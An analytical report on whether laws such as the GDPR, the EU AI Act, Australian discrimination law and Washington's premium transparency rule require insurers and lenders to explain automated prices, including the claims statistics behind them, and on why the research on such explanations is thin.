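Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

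It is uncertain whether a car insurance price is significant enough to qualify. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. European regulators have said that a prohibitively high price can also qualify, but a court might decide that a premium of 675 does not when it would otherwise have been 482.

Disclosure is also difficult when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes the leading case at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A bank refused to lend to a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked for the logic behind the score. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA could have withheld its method, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

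The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The driver would have a weaker argument against a company that sold his insurer a score. If the score raised his premium by only 10%, the insurer could say it did not draw strongly on the score.

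### What the Court means by an explanation

The CJEU explained what people can ask for in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but she could not tell from either why she had been refused.

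A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

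That last item would have given CK other people's scores, which might have shown whether the agency applied its rule consistently. But it wouldn't have included outcomes, so she still couldn't have learned whether people with low scores failed to pay their phone bills.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must make clear which of their data the system used and how, and a company can't refuse to give one because its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

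This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so an insurer could perhaps satisfy the ruling by telling the driver that he would have paid 482 without his recent claim. It would not have to give him any claims data.

The right arguably extends further. The CJEU interprets the law as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles, and says its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* describes SCHUFA's scoring as assigning a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that they will behave similarly. If a score works this way, the group is part of the procedure, and a person can hardly contest the comparison without knowing how the company chose the group and how its members behaved.

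The good-practice recommendation that companies explain any statistics they used to build a profile supports this argument. It comes from guidelines that European data protection regulators finalized in 2018. But it is in an annex that does not bind companies, and it is unclear whether "statistics" means the claim rates themselves or only a description of the analysis. The CJEU cited other parts of the guidelines in CK's case, but not this one.

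In one example from the guidelines, a motor insurer that monitors customers' driving explains that dangerous driving can raise their premiums, and offers an app that compares fictional drivers. The comparison is meant to illustrate the system's consequences, and it could do that well. Claims records of real drivers would also show whether the insurer had good grounds for the higher premiums.

Legal experts do not seem satisfied with the usual technical explanations. *The explanation dialogues* reports on nine questionnaires and six interviews with legal experts, using a loan application as the example. The experts found the explanations they were shown, which included SHAP values and similar cases with a different result, hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation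 helped people use their rights. The study is small, but it casts some doubt on the CJEU's suggestion that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger such a secret. The CJEU ruled that a country can't decide in advance to deny access. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

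Claim counts should cause fewer privacy problems than a list of individual scores. Nobody can identify a driver from 56 claims in 400 policy-years. But the group that matched the driver on every recorded fact had only two claims in 11 policy-years, so someone who knew a member might recognise that person. An insurer could combine such small groups before publishing their rates.

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the figures. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An insurer could argue that its claim rates for young city drivers qualify, because a competitor could use them to set prices. After the ruling, that would be a reason to show the figures to an authority first, but not to refuse every explanation.

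### Newer European laws

Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, people can ask a lender for a clear explanation of their credit assessment, including its logic and risks, if it involves automated processing. This covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR because the assessment need not be wholly automated. The directive does not expressly require lenders to disclose default rates, and it does not apply to insurance.

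Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when a company bases a significant decision about a person on certain high-risk AI systems, and the person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

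Annex III of the Act lists the systems concerned. They include systems for credit scoring and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in motor insurance. A 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from those requirements, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so people will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it.

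The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These permit more kinds of automated decision, but companies must still tell people about significant ones and let them contest the result. French public bodies must give more detail. A citizen affected by an algorithmic decision can ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights applied to their case. That law doesn't cover private insurers, and even if it did, the weights would show a driver the 1.4 but not the insurance claims it was based on.

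### Statistics: when an insurer has to have the data

Anti-discrimination laws come closer to requiring evidence. They often forbid companies to treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as disability, but exempt insurers that have data to justify the difference.

Section 46 of Australia's Disability Discrimination Act lets an insurer refuse cover or offer worse terms because of a disability if the insurer reasonably relies on actuarial or statistical data and the treatment is reasonable given that data and any other relevant factors. If there are no such data and the insurer can't reasonably obtain any, it can try to justify the treatment by other relevant factors alone.

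Section 107 lets the Australian Human Rights Commission or its president require the insurer to disclose the source of the data, and makes it an offence not to comply. Australia's Age Discrimination Act has a similar exemption and disclosure duty.

In *Ingram v QBE* (2015), an insurer lost because it lacked the evidence to justify an exclusion. Ella Ingram bought travel insurance for a school trip, then developed depression and had to cancel. QBE refused her claim because the policy excluded mental illness. She complained under the state of Victoria's equal opportunity law, which has a similar exemption for insurers with data. QBE brought statistics to the hearing but could not prove that it had based the exclusion on suitable data. The tribunal awarded her about A$4,300 for the cost of the trip and A$15,000 for her distress.

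The case shows the difference between using statistics to make a decision and finding them afterward to defend it. An insurer could avoid having to find them afterward by saving the claim counts whenever it sets a relativity. It would then already have most of what it needed for the driver's letter.

If the driver lived in Australia and challenged the use of his age, his insurer could cite 562 claims in 5,000 policy-years for drivers under 25 and 5,434 in 95,000 for older drivers. It would also have to show that the difference justified the factor of 1.8 for his age, after allowing for facts such as where people live. With a hundredth of the data, the 1.8 would be so uncertain that a court might well find it unreasonable to rely on. Living in a city and having made a claim are not protected characteristics, so these laws would not require the insurer to defend the 1.25 or the 1.4, even if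 it had guessed them.

Britain and the US have similar tests. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets insurers use age to assess risk only if they rely on relevant information from a source they can reasonably trust. In the US, Regulation B lets lenders use age in a credit scoring system if they developed it from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validated it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Even then, they may not count old age against an applicant. Both laws require evidence for using age, but neither generally requires the company to send that evidence to the customer with the decision.

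### The EU rule that made data public

The EU once went further and required published data to support different insurance prices for men and women. Its 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services generally prohibited such differences, but Article 5(2) let member states allow them where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk and accurate data supported the difference. States that used this exception had to ensure that the data were compiled, published and regularly updated.

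Anyone could read such data without bringing a complaint. But the duty fell on states rather than on each insurer, so market-wide tables could satisfy it. A man who paid more for car insurance could learn from these tables whether men had more accidents or more expensive ones, but not necessarily what his own insurer's records showed.

The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the exception, and the CJEU struck it down in 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that an exception without a time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The duty to publish the data ended when the exception did. The ruling did not depend on the statistics being wrong, because even an accurate claim rate cannot justify a price based on a characteristic the law forbids insurers to use.

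### What regulators asked for in late 2026

Regulators have recently paid more attention to AI in insurance and lending, mostly to how companies control it. In November 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, on AI agents that can act for customers, such as by moving money or arranging loans. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator said firms and their senior managers remain responsible for such systems, including those they buy from others. The regulator also pointed to the Consumer Duty, existing rules that require firms to give consumers the information they need.

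A driver could argue that he needs the claims record of similar drivers to decide whether to accept or dispute a price. The Consumer Duty doesn't specifically require insurers to provide that record, and the regulator's research note *Credit where credit is due* found that more information about AI-assisted credit decisions could make it harder for consumers to challenge errors. The note recommends testing explanations on real tasks instead of just asking people what they think of them. Such testing would be sensible before any law required a letter like the driver's.

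*Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports on a US proposal from December 2026 that would require insurers to keep testing their AI systems and be able to halt unauthorised actions. Testing could reveal that a model overcharges a group of drivers, but customers would benefit only indirectly unless insurers had to tell them the results.

Connecticut's 2024 bulletin on AI advises insurers what information and documents the state may request when it examines them, according to Captive International's *Connecticut issues AI bulletin for insurers*. State regulators are also discussing "model cards" that would outline how an insurer built its AI system. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* compares these cards to nutrition labels. A card could usefully include the number and age of the policies in the training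 data, though one card for a whole model would not describe the group of drivers on which one driver's price is based.

### The nearest duty, and who can use it

| Law | What it can make a company provide | Who can get it | Would it cover the driver's premium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Notice that a credit report raised the price, and where to check the report | The customer | Only if a credit report raised it |
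| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for a refusal | The loan applicant | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The person, or an authority or court if the company claims secrecy | Only if the decision is fully automated and significant enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The person, probably from December 2027 | No |
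| Australian disability and age discrimination laws | The source of the data, and evidence to defend the decision | The Human Rights Commission, or a court if someone sues | Only the part due to age |

Of the laws in force, Australia's come closest to requiring statistical grounds. An insurer can lose a discrimination case if it has no data about other people to support how it treated the customer. But a customer can't demand the figures under section 107 just by writing to the insurer. He has to complain of discrimination based on a protected characteristic. Ingram waited more than three years after her cancelled trip for a ruling, and few people would wait that long over a car insurance premium.

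European customers have an easier procedure because they can ask the company directly. The driver could ask his insurer for the logic behind his price and, citing the 2018 guidelines, for the claims record of the group it compared him with. The insurer might refuse the second request, and no CJEU ruling clearly requires it to comply. A legislator who wanted people to see these figures could combine the two approaches by letting customers request the evidence for any factor that raised their price, whether or not it is a protected characteristic.

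## Why do insurers so rarely give the statistics behind a price?

The law seldom requires or forbids insurers to report the claims behind a price, so the choice is mostly theirs. They rarely discuss that choice in public. The best evidence about their reasons comes from Washington State, where insurers spent more than a year opposing a much milder demand to tell customers why a premium had gone up.

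### What Washington's regulator found

In March 2021, Washington State's Insurance Commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency rule restricting the use of credit scores in insurance pricing. The courts later overturned it. Many insurers sent notices about changed premiums. Between February 2021 and January 2022, the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner received over 5,000 enquiries and complaints about credit scoring and unexplained prices. Its *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023) describes some of them.

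Several insurers blamed the credit-scoring ban for increases that it had hardly caused. One attributed the whole of a 28% rise to the ban, but its own breakdown attributed only 7.5% of the increase to it. That would be about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Changes to the company's base rates and to its factor for the age of the home had added far more. Another insurer gave the regulator's credit rules as the only reason for a rise of $554. When the office pressed it, the company traced $272 to its own rate revision, $142 to an added car and $138 to a switch from paying in full to paying monthly. (These add up to $552.)

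Other customers got no reason. A driver whose premium had risen by 39% was first told that insurers look at thousands of things, and then that staff at every level lacked access to the information. One company sent a detailed reply, but the office's actuaries had to decipher it for the customer.

The office picked these examples to justify a new rule, so they do not show how common such answers were. Only about 240 of the contacts were formal complaints, and the dispute over credit scores made it an unusual year. The emergency rule also took effect immediately, so some of the wrong explanations may have been mistakes made in a hurry. But some customers who got a proper explanation discovered that their insurer had removed a discount by mistake, or was charging them for a change in cover that they hadn't requested, and ended up paying less.

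### What the rule requires

Washington adopted its rule in June 2023 and has since changed the timetable. The state insurance commissioner's office proposed in October 2024 to delay the second stage by two years (*Changes to the premium transparency rule to be considered*, 2024), and then added a new stage between the first and second. PIA Western Alliance's *Washington OIC Finalizes Updated Premium Change Transparency Requirements* (2026), a notice from an association of insurance agents, reports that the office adopted the amendments on 2 July 2026 and that they took effect a month later.

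Suppose the invented driver lived in Washington and his premium had just risen from 482 to 675 because of his claim.

| Stage begins | What the insurer must provide | What the driver would learn |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A "reasonable explanation" of any increase at renewal, within 20 days of a written request | In general terms, that his claim raised the price |
| March 2027 | Up to three primary factors (the main reasons for the increase), on written request | "Claims history" |
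| January 2029 | A notice of the primary factors, sent automatically if the increase is 10% or more and on request if it is smaller | "Claims history: up 193, or 40%" |

The amount in the last row is based on *Premium change transparency* (2026), the text that the office proposed in May 2026. Under this text, explanations from January 2029 "must include the percentage or dollar change occurring to the policyholder's premium". This figure belongs in the part of the notice that explains each factor, so the text probably requires one figure per factor, though an insurer might argue that a single figure for the whole increase is enough. The text expressly says that no amounts are necessary for the 2027 stage.

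The rule covers car and home insurance only at renewal, so it doesn't help a new customer with a high quote. One commenter pointed out that a family paying $2,000 a year could also face a $199 increase without an automatic notice. The 2023 text, *Premium change transparency*, exempts insurers from disclosing credit-scoring models, trade secrets or the part of a price that depends on monitored driving. Sarah, whose car recorded her speeding, could therefore learn less about her price than a driver without a sensor.

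The insurer does not have to provide claims data at any stage. The driver would learn from the 2029 notice that his claim cost him 193, but not how often drivers with a recent claim make another. Insurers' objections to naming factors are still useful evidence, because most of those objections would apply at least as strongly to giving statistics.

### Can insurers' systems produce the figures?

The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner held five meetings with insurers and other interested parties before it adopted the rule. In its announcement, the office said it had learned that some rating formulas were so complex that insurers "can't readily specify the reasons" for a change in premium, and that some computer systems could not generate a clear answer.

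Two trade groups made a more specific objection to the office: insurers multiply their factors together, so the effects of separate changes don't add up to the total change in premium (NAMIC and Northwest Insurance Council, 2022). In their example, a home becoming a year older adds $9.59 to the premium by itself, and raising the cover for inflation adds $40.27 by itself. Together, the two changes add $50.40, rather than the sum of $49.86.

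In a separate letter sent the same day, the Northwest Insurance Council passed on a larger example from one of its member companies. A base rate of $100 and three factors of 1.5 give a premium of $337.50. One factor then falls to 1.4 and another rises to 1.7, and the premium becomes $357, an increase of $19.50. The effect of each change depends on which one the insurer applies first:

| | Factor that falls to 1.4 | Factor that rises to 1.7 | Sum |
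|---|---|---|---|
| Effect if applied first | −$22.50 | +$45.00 | $22.50 |
| Effect if applied last | −$25.50 | +$42.00 | $16.50 |
| Average of the two | −$24.00 | +$43.50 | $19.50 |

The averages in the bottom row add up exactly, but the insurer used the middle row and concluded that the requirement did not appear to be "mathematically feasible". The averages are Shapley values, which SHAP also uses to divide a prediction among features. In the home example, this method splits the extra 54 cents equally, which gives $9.86 for the older home and $40.54 for inflation.

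With ten changed factors, an insurer would have to price 1,024 combinations to calculate these averages. If the premium is simply a product of factors, there is a shortcut:

share of one factor = total change × ln(new factor ÷ old factor) ÷ ln(new premium ÷ old premium)

This gives −$23.95 and +$43.45, which also add up to $19.50. These figures differ slightly from the averages because any such division is partly a convention, and an insurer should say which one it uses. Still, either method would work as the prescribed procedure that the trade groups had asked the office for.

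Other evidence suggests that insurers can do the calculation. The office replied that nearly every breakdown it had received from insurers already showed exact or estimated dollar amounts. ResourcePro's *Oregon Adopts New Rules Requiring Insurers to Explain Premium Increases* summarises a similar rule, in force in Oregon since April 2026. On written request, an insurer there must name one to four factors that each exceed 2% of the current premium and are among the four with the largest dollar impact. To identify those factors, the insurer has to estimate their dollar impacts.

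The trade groups also said that insurers' systems do not track how much each factor contributed to a price before and after a change. That is a real obstacle for a company with old software, but the company can replace it. The problem is harder when an insurer combines many facts about a customer into one risk tier and prices the tier, because nobody may be able to tell which fact raised the price.

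Claim counts avoid most of these difficulties. An insurer can report that drivers with a recent claim made 807 claims in 10,000 policy-years without dividing a price among factors. It can also count the claims in a risk tier without knowing how much each fact contributed to the tier. The technical problem with counts is that quoting software needs the relativity of 1.4 but not the claims behind it. If the analysts who estimated the 1.4 didn't save their counts in a usable form, the company has to reconstruct them.

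### What would it cost?

Trade groups' estimates of the cost of Washington's rule were high and vague. In PIA Western Alliance's *Washington's Insurance Commissioner Issues a New Edict* (2023), Kenton Brine, president of the NW Insurance Council, put the potential cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2024 joint statement by three trade groups, quoted in full in Gangcuangco's *Insurers welcome timeline change to premium transparency rule in Washington*, gave a figure of "tens of millions, or even hundreds of millions". The groups published no calculation with it, and they assumed that the rule required a percentage or dollar amount for each factor, although the insurance commissioner's office had said in 2023 that it did not.

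The office's evidence is also limited. It surveyed insurers and received 15 responses, three of them from companies in the same group. The office had asked them about an early draft that would have made insurers itemise 100% of every change in premium, a requirement it later dropped. It estimated a cost of about $1,220 per insurance agency, assuming that 60 customers would each need half an hour of an employee's time. One commenter thought $15,000 a year was more realistic.

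Even at a high estimate, the cost might be affordable once spread over all customers. Suppose insurers spent $100 million on new systems and recovered it from five million policies. Each customer would pay $20 once, or about 2% of the average annual car premium of $1,067 that another commenter gave for the state. A small insurer would have to spread its programming costs over fewer customers, and the trade groups warned that some might leave Washington. The office decided in 2023 that the benefits outweighed the costs, but three years later it concluded that insurers needed more time to comply, which suggests that at least some of the difficulties were real.

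Claim counts could be cheaper to add than a breakdown of each customer's increase, because many customers can share the same counts. The invented insurer uses three yes-or-no features, so eight records, one for each possible group of matching drivers, would cover every customer. Real tariffs have many more combinations. Ten features with five levels each give almost 10 million, and most of those groups would be empty. An insurer with such a tariff would have to use broader groups, which raises the problems of choice described earlier. But the counts behind the individual relativities would still fit in a table of 50 rows, and the insurer could print the few rows that mattered to each customer. It would have to update the table when it changed its tariff, and date the figures because some claims arrive late.

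The trade groups also doubted that customers wanted so much detail, and warned that "information overload" could lead people to ignore the notices. The office answered that customers had repeatedly asked in writing for this kind of information. Both can be right, since a few thousand people who ask are a small share of policyholders. Providing the figures only on request would answer much of this objection and reduce the cost. The trade groups had themselves suggested a notice with up to five factors for customers who ask about a significant increase, which is close to what Washington will require from March 2027.

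Another objection, raised by Brine's group and NAMIC, is that insurers would simplify their tariffs to make them easier to explain, leaving customers with fewer products and prices to choose from. Simpler tariffs could also make careful drivers pay more of other people's claims. The earlier comparisons of pricing models suggest that the loss of accuracy would usually be modest. An insurer can avoid it by keeping its complex model and reporting the claims of everyone in the customer's price band.

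### How secret are the rates?

Insurers told the office that detailed explanations would expose confidential information to competitors. They also said they were already transparent, partly because their rates and rules "are filed and subject to public scrutiny". These claims are hard to reconcile. If an insurer's relativities are in a public filing, a competitor's actuaries can read them there, and the person most likely to remain uninformed is the customer, who doesn't know the filing exists or can't interpret it.

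Filings do not make everything public, however. Washington treats the usage-based part of a filing as confidential, and an insurer may not have filed the claim rate for every combination of features. If a competitor learned that young city drivers with a recent claim made only 0.14 claims a year, when most insurers' models predicted 0.1575, it could win their business with lower prices. One driver's letter reveals one such rate, but a competitor could collect letters from many drivers.

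An insurer could reduce this risk by publishing only the counts behind its relativities, or by giving figures for broad groups. Washington's exemption also suggests a reasonable boundary. An insurer need not disclose a secret model, but it may have to disclose information about the customer that the model produced. Insurers asked the office to delete the disclosure condition, but it refused because a dollar amount or a rate factor is a result of the model and does not reveal the model. A claim count arguably does not reveal the model either, because it comes from the insurer's records and would be the same whichever model the insurer used. European law would let an authority or a court weigh the competing interests, as described earlier.

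An insurer has a stronger case for secrecy when it buys scores from another company, since it may not know how the seller calculated them. It could still count claims among its own customers with similar scores. If its contract with the seller forbids it to publish even those counts, the insurer agreed to that restriction and could negotiate a different one.

### Gaming and other customers' privacy

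Companies that keep their models secret often say that people would otherwise game them, for example by giving false information to get a better result. In the Washington dispute, neither gaming nor other customers' privacy appears in the office's long summary of objections. Insurers may still have had these concerns. The NW Insurance Council told the office that companies might be less direct in a meeting with competitors present, and asked for individual meetings.

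Knowing the number of claims behind a low-mileage discount would not help a driver cheat. He can already learn from the application form that low mileage reduces his premium, which gives him a reason to understate his mileage, but the insurer can check the car's odometer. If he actually drives less, his risk probably falls, and the insurer should welcome that.

Claims are a more difficult case, because a driver who knows that a claim will add 193 to next year's premium might pay for a 150 repair himself. Many drivers already do this, which makes the insurer's records less complete. But the incentive again comes from the size of the surcharge, which he could learn from a few quotes, and not from the evidence for it. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, because someone planning a false claim would like to know which claims the insurer investigates.

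Privacy problems can arise even when every published group is large. Suppose one letter reports 17 claims in 120 policy-years, and another reports 18 claims in 121 policy-years for a slightly wider group. Someone who knows that the wider group adds only one driver, insured for one year, can subtract the figures and learn that she made a claim. The insurer can prevent this by setting a minimum group size and never publishing figures for two groups that differ by only a few people. That takes some care, particularly if the insurer wants to show customers several comparison groups, but statistical agencies routinely deal with the same problem. Neither gaming nor privacy seems a good reason to withhold a record of 56 claims in 400 policy-years.

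### The risk of being held to the figures

In Washington, an insurer that breaks the rule commits an "unfair and deceptive" practice and can face penalties. Insurers asked for a safe harbour to protect companies that tried in good faith to comply. The office refused, citing conflicts with existing law, but noted that insurers had a long time to prepare and that the first stage was easier.

This gives a cautious insurer a reason to disclose only the minimum. Each extra figure is another statement that could be wrong, and a count that was correct in January may be out of date by June. Legislators could solve this fairly easily by protecting insurers that publish dated counts in good faith and correct mistakes.

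Giving a correct figure can also cause trouble for an insurer. The record of matching drivers in the driver's letter gives him an argument for a lower price, and the insurer would have to spend time on his complaint even if the difference was due to chance. For another factor, the counts might show that the insurer has almost no evidence for using it. If that factor is age or disability, the insurer could then lose a discrimination case, as QBE did against Ella Ingram. This legal risk falls mostly on insurers whose prices are hardest to defend, because those with good data have less to fear from publishing it.

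### When claims do not explain the price

Kreidler's office believed that vague explanations brought insurers additional revenue. Its best evidence is the customers who got a proper explanation, found a mistake and paid less. The office did not report how many there were, and it offered no evidence that insurers were vague on purpose. But even an insurer with no plan to mislead anyone has little incentive to explain its prices well, because it pays for the explanation and loses revenue if the explanation exposes an overcharge.

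The trade groups relied on competition instead. A customer unhappy with an explanation can go to another insurer, which they called the customer's "ultimate power". This works well if one company has set its price too high, but badly if every insurer sees the same mistake, such as somebody else's accident on the driver's record. The driver would then get high quotes everywhere and might never find out why.

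Insurers that price according to demand have a further reason to leave out the statistics. In the earlier example, the insurer charged the driver an extra 45 because people like him seldom leave. To explain the 45 honestly in a full letter, the insurer would have to tell him that he was likely to pay it. Some American states, including Washington, have told insurers not to price in this way, so the dispute there offers little evidence of how often this motive matters. Elsewhere, an insurer that explained its prices in full would have to stop charging the 45 or admit to it, and better software would not change that.

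Premium caps could produce a similar gap between claims and price, but insurers have less reason to hide the caps. If the insurer limited the driver's increase to 20%, he would pay 579 this year and 675 next year, so his premium would rise another 17% without a second accident. Washington includes premium capping among the primary factors, so from 2029 he would automatically get a notice explaining the cap.

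Washington's rule allows insurers to tell customers more than it requires, so an insurer there could add claim counts to its letters now. But it would bear the cost alone, and its competitors could read the figures without publishing their own. Customers might not reward it either, since participants in the experiments described earlier tended to rate explanations based on similar cases as less fair than other kinds. A requirement on every insurer would remove the disadvantage of going first and let customers compare the evidence behind two quotes.

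## How much research is there on this goal, and why not more?

Researchers, as well as insurers, could work out how to show a driver the claims behind his price. They could use public records and volunteers, but few seem to have tried, despite much interest in explanations generally. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, the field that develops and studies explanations of automated systems. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people.

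### What the published counts include

The 0.7% is probably too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for pairs of words such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and then read the 253 papers that remained. They did not search for "user study", a very common name for this kind of work. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, even though it included only studies of working models. If the 0.7% were right, all other fields together would have produced only about 50, which is hard to believe.

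Many of the 18,254 papers also had no obvious need for such a test. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 papers that apply explanation methods, including work on earthquakes, groundwater and grape leaf disease, where the predictions are not about people.

A better guide may be how many papers that introduce a new explanation method include a user study. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed 312 such papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 22% did. Still, Suh and colleagues reasonably point out that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. Some of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and in many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation "explainable".

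These figures don't show how many explanations reported what happened in past cases. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues come closer, because they recorded what each explanation contained. In 58 of their 82 studies, the explanations showed which features mattered, and in 20 they showed something about the dataset, though not necessarily outcomes. Only one study used an influence method to find important training cases. The participants were mostly medical staff and students, and only three studies tested explanations on people who had experienced the condition in question.

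*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) cites 16 studies that showed people how much each feature mattered to a prediction, nine that showed the model's confidence and eight that showed similar cases. It cites only two that showed aggregate statistics about the training data, and one of those appears to be Dodge and colleagues' experiment on reoffending. Ma wrote the survey in 2022, so it leaves out later work.

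In *Explanation Ontology*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) already included statistical explanations among nine types for designers to choose from. Their sample question was "What percentage of people with this condition have recovered?" But when they asked diabetes specialists what a decision-support system should explain, more than half of the explanations needed drew on everyday experience or the patient's circumstances. A designer who consults only doctors might never learn that a patient wants the percentage.

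The best-known count for insurance comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Insurance*, a 2022 review of 103 papers published between 2000 and 2021. The count isn't limited to research on explanation, because the reviewers included papers that applied AI to insurance, many of them about detecting fraud, and then graded how explainable the methods were. Only two of the 103 titles mention explanations or explainable AI. One of those papers, by Bove and colleagues, presents an interface that explains insurance prices to people without expert knowledge. The reviewers left out industry reports, which often omit their methods, so the review can't show what insurers have tried internally. For finance more broadly, Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024) found 138 relevant articles from 2005 to 2022 in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*. They sorted the articles by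 financial task, which doesn't show whom the explanations were for.

All of these counts can miss work that goes by another name. Actuarial credibility theory, the QRISK3 heart-risk calculator and Stanford's reports on similar patients provide parts of a statistical explanation, but a search for "explainable AI" might find none of them. The goal as a whole seems under-researched, though several of its parts have large literatures.

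### Why the existing work does not add up

Researchers who look for influential training cases seldom report what happened in those cases, and research on interpretable models is mostly written for analysts. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) develops a definition of interpretability for actuaries, drawing on an earlier one that requires a system's behaviour and predictions to be "understandable to humans". A model could meet that requirement even if nobody reported how many policies support each part of it. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) also assesses an interpretable model for use by actuaries.

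Fernandes Machado and Huang conclude that work on explaining insurance prices has mostly served regulators and insurers' internal controls. Helman, Tautan and colleagues (2024), for example, wrote *Explainable AI for C-Level Executives in Insurance* for senior managers. Wu (2024), in *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, tested SHAP explanations of a motor insurance GLM on actuarial professionals. Fernandes Machado and Huang do address the policyholder, but their method shows him what to change, not what happened to similar drivers. They quote a 2021 report in which the Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, said practitioners should be able to explain a model's inputs and outputs to the people it affects. The profession has therefore accepted part of the goal, at least in principle.

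A good letter to the driver would need actuaries to produce the claim counts, statisticians to justify the comparison group, and psychologists to test the wording. A paper that only showed claim counts next to a price might not seem new enough to publish in any of these fields. This is a guess at why there isn't more research, but there is some evidence for other causes.

### Likely causes

Companies that use explanations have mostly wanted them for their own staff. In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations and found that most explanation tools in use served engineers who were debugging models, not the people the models affected. An engineer can look up the claim rate of young city drivers in the company's records, which the drivers can't see, so a tool built for engineers doesn't have to report it.

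More recent evidence is more about which tools firms use than about who sees the results. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that feature importance and Shapley values were the most common explanation methods. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Insurance Domain* looks at how far Dutch insurers had adopted explanation techniques. Neither shows how often customers receive an explanation, so it is unclear whether Bhatt and colleagues' finding still holds.

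Researchers have also concentrated on yes-or-no decisions. In the healthcare studies, 92 models sorted cases into categories and only 11 predicted a number. Fernandes Machado and Huang say that research on counterfactual explanations has concentrated on decisions such as loan approvals and often overlooked claim frequency and cost. A refused applicant will obviously ask what would have led to approval, but a driver who pays 675 has to ask whether that is too much, and he needs to know about other drivers' claims to answer.

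Another common explanation is a shortage of public insurance data. Many studies use the same French motor records. Fernandes Machado and Huang had 57,832 real flood claims, but had to use 98,058 artificial policies for monitored drivers. *Bridging transparency in insurance claims prediction* compares explanation tools on real driving data from 14,642 vehicles and describes that dataset as unique.

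This shortage explains less of the lack of research than it seems to. Anyone can take the French records, pick a driver and count the claims of similar drivers. But the records don't include the price each customer paid, the explanation they got or whether they complained. Insurers have that information and decide who may study it, which may be why Binns and colleagues had to invent the customers in their study.

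There is also no standard test on which a statistical explanation could score best. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* defines a "correct" explanation as one that is faithful to the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. The review covers 361 papers and cites about 60 that compared explanations with what experts would expect, but only two that checked whether the uncertainty stated in an explanation was accurate.

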